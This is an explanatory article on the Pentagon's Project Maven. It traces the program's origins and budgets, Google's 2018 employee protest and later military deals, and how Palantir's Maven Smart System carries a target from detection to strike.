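# Project Maven: the Pentagon's AI targeting program and the dispute over it

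## How the Pentagon set up, funded and ran Project Maven

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense program that uses artificial intelligence for military intelligence and targeting. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, created it on 26 April 2017 under the official name Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. It began with software that searched drone video for people and vehicles. Google worked on the project until its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir later became the main software supplier. Palantir's Maven Smart System (MSS) shows sensor data and AI detections on a single map and is used to manage each target through to a strike. People often call MSS "Maven", but the Pentagon program has also included several other AI efforts.

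Work's problem was too much drone footage. American drones send back full-motion video, a continuous picture of the ground below, and analysts had to watch it by eye. By 2017 they faced millions of hours of it. At a March 2026 demonstration, Cameron Stanley, who later led Maven and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described people staring at a screen for 16 hours a day. "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things," he said (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

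Object detection offered some relief. An object detector is software that draws a box around a thing in an image and names its class, such as person or vehicle. It learns to do this from labelled data, which are images on which people have already marked the objects. A detector that cannot interpret the scene can still be useful if it directs the analyst to the right few seconds of video.

Software of this kind is decision support, meaning that it informs or recommends while a person decides whether to strike. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Maven's leaders presented the program as decision support from the start, and Breaking Defense, reporting on its creation in April 2017, said that Work had never been after killer robots. It also pointed out that aides who prepare a boss's options make much of the decision, and that software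 might come to do the same. This concern applies to every later version of Maven.

### Work's memo

Work founded the team with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the department needed AI and machine learning to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", and that it had so far taken only "tentative steps".

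Work first gave the team the narrow task of fielding technology to automate or assist the processing of video from tactical and medium-altitude drones, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team had to organise the labelling of data and develop, buy or adapt algorithms. It also had to find out what computing power it needed and how to get it. Finally, it had to fit the algorithms into existing programs of record in 90-day "sprints". A program of record is an approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget plans.

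Other clauses extended the team's remit well beyond drone video. After the first successful sprints, the team was to apply similar technology to other areas of defense intelligence. It was also to consolidate the algorithm-based projects already under way across the Pentagon's intelligence organisations.

The under secretary of defense for intelligence oversaw the project, and that office's director for warfighter support led the team. A steering group included senior people from the Joint Staff, the armed services and the general counsel's office. But the team reported directly to Work every month, and its first report was due on 1 May, five days after he signed the memo.

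Work had largely created the Third Offset Strategy, the Obama administration's plan to regain a technological lead over Russia and China, and AI had become its centrepiece. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technologists and academics chaired by Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, had also urged the department to build up its AI and machine learning. It is hard to establish how much the board contributed to Maven itself, because Work referred in his memo to "numerous studies" without naming any.

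### Shanahan, Cukor and the first algorithms

Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general, directed Maven from April 2017 to December 2018. He reported to Work on the project and argued for its wider purpose of being the "spark that kindles the flame front of artificial intelligence" across the department. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, was the team's chief.

Cukor left the stronger mark. Katrina Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her 2026 book on the program, that people admired and feared him, and that his staff used his name as a verb for working tremendous hours. He thought the Pentagon's bureaucracy had repeatedly let down its forces overseas and undervalued software. He also wanted to use defense money to tie young American AI companies to the United States before they sought customers in China. His most disputed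 decision was to push barely tested systems into live wars. He argued that AI would improve, and troops would learn to trust it, only if they used it before it was ready.

Manson also reports that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects, although the public emphasis was on sorting video. Cukor was more guarded at a technology conference in July 2017, where, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he said that AI would not be selecting a target in combat "any time soon" and would complement the human operator. The two accounts are compatible, since software can help people find targets without choosing any, but the department's budget papers favour Manson's reading. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), written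 less than two years after Work's memo, describes Maven algorithms for "Automatic Target Recognition" and lists greater lethality, through faster and better decisions by commanders, among the program's performance measures.

But the first build was modest. Cukor told the July conference that the team was concentrating on 38 classes of object that the department needed to detect, especially in the fight against ISIS. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before. He said an algorithm was about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container of software and hardware.

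Most of the work went into data and hardware rather than those 75 lines. Government analysts and engineers reviewed and cleaned up the footage, a commercial labelling company provided services on unclassified and classified networks, and the department began acquiring graphics processors for training. By December 2017 people had labelled about 150,000 images by hand, and the team expected to reach a million in January.

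The team fielded its first algorithms that same month, less than eight months after the memo. Accounts differ on where they were first used. Gregory Allen, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 2017, reported that they had gone in early December to intelligence analysts supporting drone missions against ISIS. In 2025, *The Washington Post* placed the first real use, also in 2017, in East Africa, where US special forces were pursuing al-Shabaab, the Islamist group based in Somalia. Allen was writing at the time, which makes his account more credible, but officials were then presenting Maven to the public as a weapon against ISIS, and a special forces mission in Somalia is the kind of operation that often becomes public only later.

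### Buying software that is never finished

"You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor told the conference. In 2017 the Pentagon still bought software much as it bought hardware, in a sequence of research and development, testing, production and upkeep. That sequence suits a product that is complete when it leaves the factory, but a detector may need new training data and a new version to handle a new landscape, camera or type of vehicle.

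The Maven team got around this by using Broad Agency Announcements, a form of research contracting in which an agency publishes a problem and companies propose solutions. Software developed under these contracts stayed in the research and development category for as long as the work continued, so the team could pay for successive updates without starting a new purchase for each one. The department had also given Cukor rapid acquisition authorities and about 36 months to work out what the government should do itself and what it should leave to industry.

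Cukor decided that the vendor would keep the intellectual property in its platform and the government would own whatever Maven configured on top. Palantir, for example, kept its core software, while the government acquired the Maven-specific logic. This may be why descriptions of MSS seem to contradict one another. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, writes that the government owns the platform, while Stanley, in the March 2026 demonstration, called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". Splitting ownership made it easier to attract commercial firms that would never have signed away their main product. It also means that the Pentagon cannot simply move its configurations to another supplier, because they are built on a platform it does not own.

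The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General, later examined how the team supervised its contractors. Its *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covers four contracts and one cooperative agreement from between September 2018 and February 2020. ECS Federal, a technology contractor, held three of the contracts and MORSE Corporation held the fourth. The cooperative agreement went to Carnegie Mellon University and a team of academic institutions. The evaluation does not cover Palantir, whose contracts later mattered most.

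The evaluators read work statements, progress reports and invoices, and interviewed the officials in charge. They found that the officials had followed the regulations and supervised closely. Maven's staff met the contractors and reviewed the finances every week, and inspected the algorithms at each round of fielding and testing. But they had not written their method down. They had made up measures and procedures as they went, because the department's existing ones did not fit AI, and the Inspector General warned that lapses could follow once the program grew and people left. The risk was real because Maven's chief also served as technical monitor for all the awards.

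The team produced written procedures during the evaluation, which was enough to close that recommendation. A second recommendation, that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider using Maven's methods elsewhere, stayed open. Neither outcome shows whether the algorithms worked. The Inspector General had evaluated Maven itself in November 2019, but that report is classified.

### The money

Maven started with about $70 million. For fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019, the Office of the Secretary of Defense requested $221.2 million for research, $20.8 million for operations and $8.2 million for procurement. Officials said the increase was an investment in AI infrastructure that other missions could also use. By then Maven had expanded beyond drone video to captured enemy material, acoustic intelligence, infrared satellite data and publicly available information.

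Officials expected the surge to be brief. In the same papers, they forecast about $45 million of research money for fiscal 2021 and about the same in each of the next three years. But the Pentagon asked for $250 million for fiscal 2021, and House and Senate negotiators agreed to authorise it.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $70 million | Initial funding |
| 2020 | $221.2 million requested | Research and development for Project Maven |
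| 2021 | $250 million requested | Project Maven |
| 2027 | more than $1.5 billion requested | Wider access to MSS |

The series is incomplete. The 2020 papers show zeros for fiscal 2018 and 2019 because the department had just moved Maven from another budget line, and from 2023 much of the program belonged to an intelligence agency whose budget is secret. The last row also measures something different. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) gives the $1.5 billion as a request to extend access to Palantir's system across the services. A headline on DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* page puts the fiscal 2027 request at more than $2 billion for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's wider plan to link its sensors, weapons and decision-makers in one network. Congress may grant less than the Pentagon requests. A contract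 ceiling, such as the nearly $1.3 billion on Palantir's MSS contract, is the most that the Pentagon may spend under the contract, and it may spend less.

### From one office to the next

Maven belonged to the under secretary for intelligence for its first five years. In 2018 the Pentagon created a second AI organisation, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), to spread the technology through the rest of the department. Shanahan left Maven to become the JAIC's first director, but Maven did not move with him. In 2022 the Pentagon folded the JAIC into the new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO).

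Preparations to move Maven were also under way by then. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that reviews what the military needs, had supported giving the project a permanent owner, and in April 2022 officials announced that most of it would go to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Maven's detectors clearly fit NGA's work, which is analysing imagery. DefenseScoop reports in *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* that responsibilities began to split around 2022 between NGA and the CDAO, while the intelligence under secretary's office took certain duties.

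The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) shared responsibility for the Maven Smart System (MSS). The CDAO signed the main contract for it in 2024, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. NGA administered the system and decided whether it was secure enough to run on military networks.

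The split also produced two programs of record, which are easy to confuse. NGA's share of the project became one in November 2023, under the name Maven. MSS still lacked that status in its own right when Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, set out to make it a program of record in a memo of 9 March 2026. He wanted the change complete by the end of the fiscal year in September.

Feinberg's four-page document contained almost two dozen instructions. NGA was to hand the administration, oversight and support of MSS to a program office in the CDAO. Oversight was to move within 30 days, according to Reuters in *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (March 2026). The under secretary for research and engineering would take over the security approvals, and all MSS contracts would move to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. Feinberg also asked for a plan to speed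 up CJADC2. The plan was to include the option of creating a new CJADC2 office, which might become the permanent home of MSS.

Feinberg's main argument was that becoming a program of record would give MSS stable funding, because such programs have a dedicated line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan. He added that the status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) noted that every combatant command already used the system, so the memo mainly made MSS hard to remove.

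Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought becoming a program of record would help Maven, because the armed services tend to organise training and maintenance only once a system has that status. But she told DefenseScoop that Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and that the new status might stifle what made it popular. A former senior defense official, speaking anonymously, worried that the military would become dependent on Palantir, which would have a place for a decade if MSS became its only platform for command and control.

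Public reports do not show whether the change took effect on time. In August 2026 the CDAO had a new program director for MSS, Colonel Molly Solsbury, but a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". Earlier in the year its leaders had suggested a new program of record that would merge MSS with another CDAO system, Edge Data Mesh. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the transition as something Feinberg had directed, although two of the officials responsible for the system had spoken about it at length that day. The Marine Corps extended its MSS licence to the whole service from 1 October, and Terrill's report on that agreement does not mention a change of status.

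Feinberg had authorised the research and engineering office to adjust his timetable wherever a step threatened to interrupt the delivery of MSS to troops, so a delay would not have needed a new order from him. The future of the older program at NGA is also unclear. Manson told DefenseScoop in the spring that nothing should change for it on paper, and that she meant to check. By August DefenseScoop was calling Project Maven "now-defunct".

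## Google's contract, the employee protest and the withdrawal

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017, five months after Work's memo, and left when its 18-month contract ended. It worked as a partner of ECS Federal, the contractor whose later Maven awards the Inspector General examined. This arrangement made Google's involvement hard for outsiders to see.

Google wanted the contract kept quiet. Aileen Black, of its defense sales team, told colleagues that no press release could go out without both partners' consent, and that the Defense Department "will not say anything about Google without our approval". The Intercept made her emails public in *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Black expected the news to get out eventually and thought Google should announce it first, but the company did not. Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google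 Cloud, called the subject "red meat to the media" and feared a story about Google secretly building AI weapons.

### What Google earned and what it supplied

After the story broke, Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million. In September 2017, Black had put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, out of a total of $25–30 million, and had added that, as the program grew, spending "is budgeted at 250 M per year".

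The Intercept interpreted the $250 million as Google's expected revenue. Black may instead have meant the Pentagon's planned spending on all of Maven. That reading fits the department's later budget requests, which total $250.2 million for fiscal 2020. The $15 million is harder to explain. Google's spokesperson declined to discuss the emails.

Google stood to gain more than its fee. Black wrote that Maven was "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing. She also wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up a security certification for Google's cloud, which she called "priceless". She was probably thinking of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years.

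Greene (2018) described the Maven work in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* as a "limited contract" for "low-res object identification" in drone footage. Google also said it was providing only open-source software, which the military could have used without its help. But an internal timeline shows much closer involvement. In October 2017 Shanahan met 50 members of Google's Maven team, and a week later Google staff visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use the product. Google's engineers were working on the user interface and on detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking objects. The analysts were due to start testing in June 2018, so the algorithms that the Pentagon's Maven team fielded in December 2017 probably came from other suppliers.

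Google also needed labelled data. In October 2017 it sent raw images to CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight), which splits large jobs into small tasks for online gig workers. The images were wide-area motion imagery, in which a single camera system can cover a whole town. Workers marked the buildings, trees and other objects in them. According to leaked documents, the eventual aim was to let an official click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it.

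Will Pleskow, a Figure Eight account executive, confirmed to The Intercept (2019) that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military. Customers could choose whether to identify themselves and usually stayed anonymous. Crowd-work sites paid as little as $1 an hour, and Figure Eight had many workers in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia. Pleskow had heard of no ethical complaints from the workers, but they had not been told what the work was for.

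### The protest of 2018

Many Google employees first heard of Maven in late February 2018, when word spread inside the company. Gizmodo broke the story on 6 March. The same day, *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018), published by The Intercept, revealed that Google's contract ran through ECS Federal. Google responded that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

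Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. IT-Online (2018) printed their letter, which opens with the belief "that Google should not be in the business of war". They asked Pichai to cancel the project immediately, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times reported more than 3,100 signatures in April. By May there were nearly 4,000, or roughly one employee in twenty, and about a dozen people were resigning. Gizmodo (2018) called the departures the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some of those leaving had wider complaints, chiefly that executives had become less open with staff and less interested in their objections.

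Greene defended the contract, but at a meeting in April she told employees that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. According to Fortune (2018), she also said she was sorry that Google had signed before any such guidelines existed.

The employees had outside support from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons. By 25 June, 1,179 people had signed ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd. They asked Google to end the contract, keep its users' personal data out of military operations and support an international ban on autonomous weapons.

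On 1 June Greene told the cloud division that Google would not renew the contract. The company would finish the existing term, which ran to March 2019, and did not promise to refuse other military AI work, according to The Intercept (2018). The employees had asked for immediate cancellation and a permanent ban. Within a week of the announcement, Google adopted a policy narrower than the ban they had requested.

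Google stopped building Maven's detectors but did not fully withdraw from the project. Shortly before the contract ended, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

### The arguments over withdrawal

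Greene had assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, because once the military had the software, it could easily use it to assist with the same tasks.

ICRAC's signatories illustrated the point with signature strikes, in which American forces attack people because of their pattern of behaviour rather than anything they are known to have done. A detector may correctly find a man beside a truck while the officers watching wrongly infer that he is a militant. A more accurate detector does not correct that inference and may only help them act on it faster. The signatories also expected commanders who came to trust the software to cut back human review. Google could not answer this argument by promising that its detector was accurate or that it controlled no weapon, because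 the argument holds even if both promises are true.

Other objections concerned Google itself. Asaro, a New School scholar who co-wrote the ICRAC letter, asked whether a global company "with intimate access to the lives of billions" should strengthen one country's military. Google holds the email, photographs and locations of people in almost every country, including those where American drones fly. The ICRAC signatories feared that it might one day combine such data with military surveillance, though they gave no evidence that it had supplied any to Maven. Employees had learned of the project by rumour, months after Google signed the contract. One employee who resigned told Gizmodo that the company should have dealt with the ethics first, which Greene had more or less conceded.

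Google's leaders said the software was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. They had a serious case, because a tired analyst can miss a civilian whom a detector might spot walking into the frame just before a strike.

The words "non-offensive uses only" are harder to defend. The Pentagon listed greater lethality among Maven's aims in its own budget papers, and US forces later used the program in strikes. Google could describe what its software did, but it had no say in how commanders used the results. Greene acknowledged in June 2018 that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology". The open-source defense was weaker still, because nobody would have needed to pay Google $15 million if the free software had been enough.

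Robert Work, who had left the Pentagon in 2017, was among the sharpest critics of the withdrawal. He complained that Google was turning away from the US military while running an AI research centre in Beijing. He expected the centre's work to reach the Chinese armed forces. He also thought the employees had considered the people the software might harm but ignored the troops and civilians it might save. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military.

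The complaint about China shows that Google was inconsistent, but it is a weak argument against the protesters, who had not opened the Beijing centre. Later in 2018, many employees also protested against Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine. Work's point about lives is stronger. The United States was going to carry out drone strikes with or without Google, and it may use worse tools if the companies with the best computer vision refuse to help. But after Google left, Maven's budget rose and other companies took over the work. The Pentagon has published no comparison, so it is unknown whether their detectors were worse than Google's would have been.

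### Other companies and the AI workforce

Clarifai, a much smaller image-recognition company in New York, also worked on Maven, and some of its staff objected. Its founder, Matt Zeiler, argued publicly in June 2018 that the project would save the lives of soldiers and civilians, and the company kept working on it. Liz O'Sullivan, an employee who had asked Zeiler to rule out work on autonomous weapons, resigned in early 2019.

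The leaders of Google's main cloud rivals took Zeiler's side. In October 2018 Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, said that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. That month Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company would keep selling to the military and try to influence the rules from within. Microsoft would let employees who objected move to other work, whereas Google's petitioners wanted the company itself to stop the military work.

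Surveys suggest that most AI professionals were less hostile to the military than the headlines implied. Catherine Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed American AI professionals and reported in 2020 that most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and were more willing if the project had a humanitarian use. Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, found strong opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons and far less opposition to work on military logistics. Willingness therefore depended heavily on the application, and Maven was hard to classify because its leaders described it as a tool for sorting video while its opponents saw it as the first stage of a weapon.

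Employees at other companies protested too, usually with less success. In 2019 Microsoft workers asked their company to drop a contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets, and Nadella, the chief executive, refused. At Google, organising became riskier. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) reported the claims of two women who had helped lead a walkout by some 20,000 staff over sexual harassment. One of them, Meredith Whittaker, had been prominent in the Maven protest. Google denied retaliating. In 2024 it fired workers who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel. Fortune (2024) reported that No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the protests, called the firings illegal and that Google dismissed its account as "just nonsense".

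### The AI Principles, 2018 to 2025

On 7 June 2018, Google published the principles that Greene had promised. It listed seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and the applications it would not pursue. It ruled out weapons and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights.

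Google remained open to much military work, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and said it would look for more ways to help. In Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, Asaro called the pledge on weapons "really strong" but considered the one on surveillance too loose, asking, "Who and what dictates the norm?"

The principles may not have barred Maven. A detector that helps an analyst sort video can help to injure people without having that as its "principal purpose". Google also said it would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or building something for a particular customer. Under that test, it could stop building the Maven detectors and still rent ordinary computing power to whichever company took over the work. In October 2018, Google decided not to bid for JEDI, partly because it could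 not be sure that the work would fit its principles.

Google's cloud division pressed to relax the limits, while some of the company's AI researchers wanted to tighten them. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* quotes TIME's description of a dispute between the laboratory and the cloud division, which was selling DeepMind's technology to several militaries.

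On 4 February 2025, Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. In *Responsible AI*, the accompanying blog post, James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in it. They said Google would still follow "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and ask whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Unlike the 2018 list, that test leaves the company free to decide either way.

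The post did not mention that the pledges were gone, and Senator Edward Markey criticised the omission in a letter. No Tech for Apartheid accused Google of withdrawing a concession that workers had won through the Maven protest. The order of events in 2018 supports the group's claim that the pledges came from the protest.

### The classified agreement of 2026

On 27 April 2026 Google signed an agreement to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) said that the agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and that classified networks handle mission planning and weapons targeting. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google amended an existing contract to provide access through an API, which lets the customer's own software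 call the model. The agreement has not been publicly tied to Maven, but it permits the kind of use that the 2018 protesters had feared.

The agreement states that Gemini "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI thought the terms oblige Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safeguards in a similar deal, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The comparison is provisional because OpenAI has published only part of its contract.

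Google still distinguishes between general-purpose tools and custom weapons. In February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. The distinction gave some protection when Google was selling basic computing, but a general-purpose model that can read intelligence and help plan a mission needs much less adaptation to be useful for targeting.

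More than 600 employees from DeepMind and the cloud division had signed a letter to Pichai before the deal became public. They asked Google to refuse all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that they also asked for an ethics board with employee members. Their objection was a stronger version of the 2018 complaint about secrecy, because on a classified network most engineers could not check how the military used their work, even if Google's managers wanted to tell them.

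According to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract*, Walker replied in a memo that Google had "proudly" worked with defense departments and would continue to do so. The letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total, although the workforce had more than doubled since then.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that staff now have less leverage because layoffs have made them easier to replace and companies hope AI will replace some engineers. She said employees also find it harder to organise because Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had never heard of the agreement because management had not clearly announced it. Google's competitors OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have now accepted similar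 terms, and the Pentagon cut off Anthropic for refusing them.

Some employees tried to change the terms from inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026 after he left, Turner describes lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and writing a framework of limits for government contracts. He says Google never evaluated the framework. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that by June a Google director had resigned over the contracts.

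Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on power grids, also resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. As she left, she helped force Google to back down over gagging former staff, according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

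Others turned to unions. On 12 November 2026 two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to trigger a ballot at DeepMind. About 1,000 staff would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has negotiated in good faith. The law would require Google to respect the ballot result, but compulsory recognition in Britain covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so a victory would not by itself give DeepMind's staff a say over military contracts.

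## How the Maven system works and who builds it

Palantir became Project Maven's main software company after Google let its contract lapse in March 2019. In December 2019, Business Insider reported that Palantir called the work Tron, after the 1982 film. Google had worked largely on detectors, whereas Palantir provides the software that displays detections and passes targets from one person to the next. Other companies make the detectors, and NGA has overseen their production.

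### The other contractors

Palantir began as one of many companies working under ECS Federal, Google's former partner on the project, and later became joint lead contractor with ECS. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes ECS as the systems integrator, the company that finds the other suppliers and gets their products to work together.

Suppliers came and went in 90-day cycles. Maven sometimes gave several of them the same task to see whose product worked best, and at various times it had two companies designing the user interface, two providing cloud computing and several supplying detectors. At least 21 companies took part, and some of the people Probasco interviewed put the number as high as 70. They included Microsoft, IBM, Raytheon, the satellite company Maxar, small AI firms such as Clarifai, and Amazon Web Services, which already handled classified data for the intelligence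 agencies. MORSE Corporation tested the algorithms continuously. Some companies worked at a loss or before signing a contract, which few start-ups can afford to do for long.

Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, joined in 2018. It supplied software that combines readings from different sensors, and computers that process the data near the sensors. In December 2024, Anduril and Palantir agreed to connect Anduril's field network, Lattice Mesh, to MSS.

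The detectors also depend on companies that label images. By 2024 people had labelled at least four million pictures of warships and other military objects for Maven, up from 150,000 at the end of 2017. NGA awarded a contract to one labelling company, Enabled Intelligence, in November 2025.

### From drone video to a shared map

Maven had expanded beyond drone video by 2019, but it was still mainly a tool for intelligence analysts. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, turned it into a targeting system. Cukor had long wanted AI to connect intelligence with operations. He found allies in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman at the corps, and its commander, General Erik Kurilla.

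The corps developed MSS through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding, choosing and firing on targets, first in simulations and then with live ammunition, while company engineers worked beside them and noted what to change. Some soldiers were sceptical at first, and some intelligence officials resented losing money they had planned to spend on analysis.

Artillery officers need to find targets where no drone is overhead, so the system needed more than video. Satellites provide photographs and synthetic-aperture radar images, which are made from radar echoes and can be taken at night and through cloud. Infrared sensors detect heat. Intercepted communications can reveal where a transmitter is, and captured documents or public posts may show what a building is for. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources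 into MSS in 2024, according to Manson's book. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the number has since risen considerably.

These sources used different formats, and analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Cukor said in March 2026 that analysts had once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

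MSS combines data from different feeds through a shared data model, or ontology. The model defines the kinds of things users care about, such as vehicles, airfields and friendly units, and what the system should record about each, such as its position and the time of the last report. Software translates every feed into these terms. A radar image and a drone video can then both update the record of a single truck, and the map shows one truck instead of two unrelated marks. Planning and logistics tools can use the same record.

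The model also lets MSS tailor what users see to their role and security clearance, which allowed NATO members to join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. But a mistake in a shared record reaches every user, such as when the software merges reports of two trucks into one, or when a building changes use and nobody updates its entry.

### Following one target through MSS

Suppose an enemy missile launcher is parked at the edge of a village. A satellite photographs it, and the image arrives in MSS. The image may already be old, and the launcher may have moved.

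A detector then scans the image, and MSS draws a yellow box around the launcher. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and places that must not be struck. The detector can miss the launcher or put a yellow box around a fuel lorry instead. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne told Probasco that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall, but this safeguard works only if someone notices the problem.

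An analyst then checks the label. MSS makes this quick, which helps a tired analyst but also makes it easier to approve a box without looking closely. The analyst may also identify the launcher correctly without knowing about the people sleeping in the house beside it.

If the analyst accepts the detection, the launcher goes onto a target list. Staff then decide whether it is a lawful target and how urgent it is, using whatever else the map shows about the area. If the list of protected sites leaves out a nearby clinic, staff may not know the clinic is there.

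The software now proposes aircraft or artillery for the strike and ranks them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, none of which measures the danger to civilians. MSS can show where civilians live, so the staff can consider them separately, but the top-ranked option may be the fastest rather than the safest for civilians.

An officer with the authority to order the strike then approves or rejects it. By this stage software has found the target and suggested the weapon, and other people have confirmed both. At the March 2026 demonstration, Stanley described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click." The officer deciding on the strike may have little time and no independent source of information.

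MSS sends the approved order to the system that controls the weapon. For artillery this is the Army's existing fire-control software, and for aircraft it can be an air operations centre. In an exercise in early 2023, a B-52 bomber dropped live munitions on a training target after Maven sent the data to an air operations centre. Electronic transfer avoids the errors people make when they retype coordinates, but it doesn't correct coordinates that were already wrong.

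Finally, drones or satellites photograph the site again, and analysts record the damage in MSS. They can usually see whether a launcher has burned, but they have much more difficulty telling from above who was inside a collapsed building. The record of a strike may therefore be wrong about the people killed, even if it is accurate about the equipment destroyed.

### What language models add

A large language model is software that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write in ordinary language. Palantir connects such models to MSS through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). A user can ask about the battlefield in plain words, get a summary of a long document, or ask for possible courses of action. In a demonstration Palantir published in 2023, an analyst questioned an assistant about enemy forces, received several proposed plans and moved one forward in the same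 window. These features were still planned at the time.

Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed also show more routine uses. One tool works with documents that users upload, and another lets them build assistants for particular jobs. A third helps officers apply the rules on what intelligence they may share with allies, which is normally a slow process.

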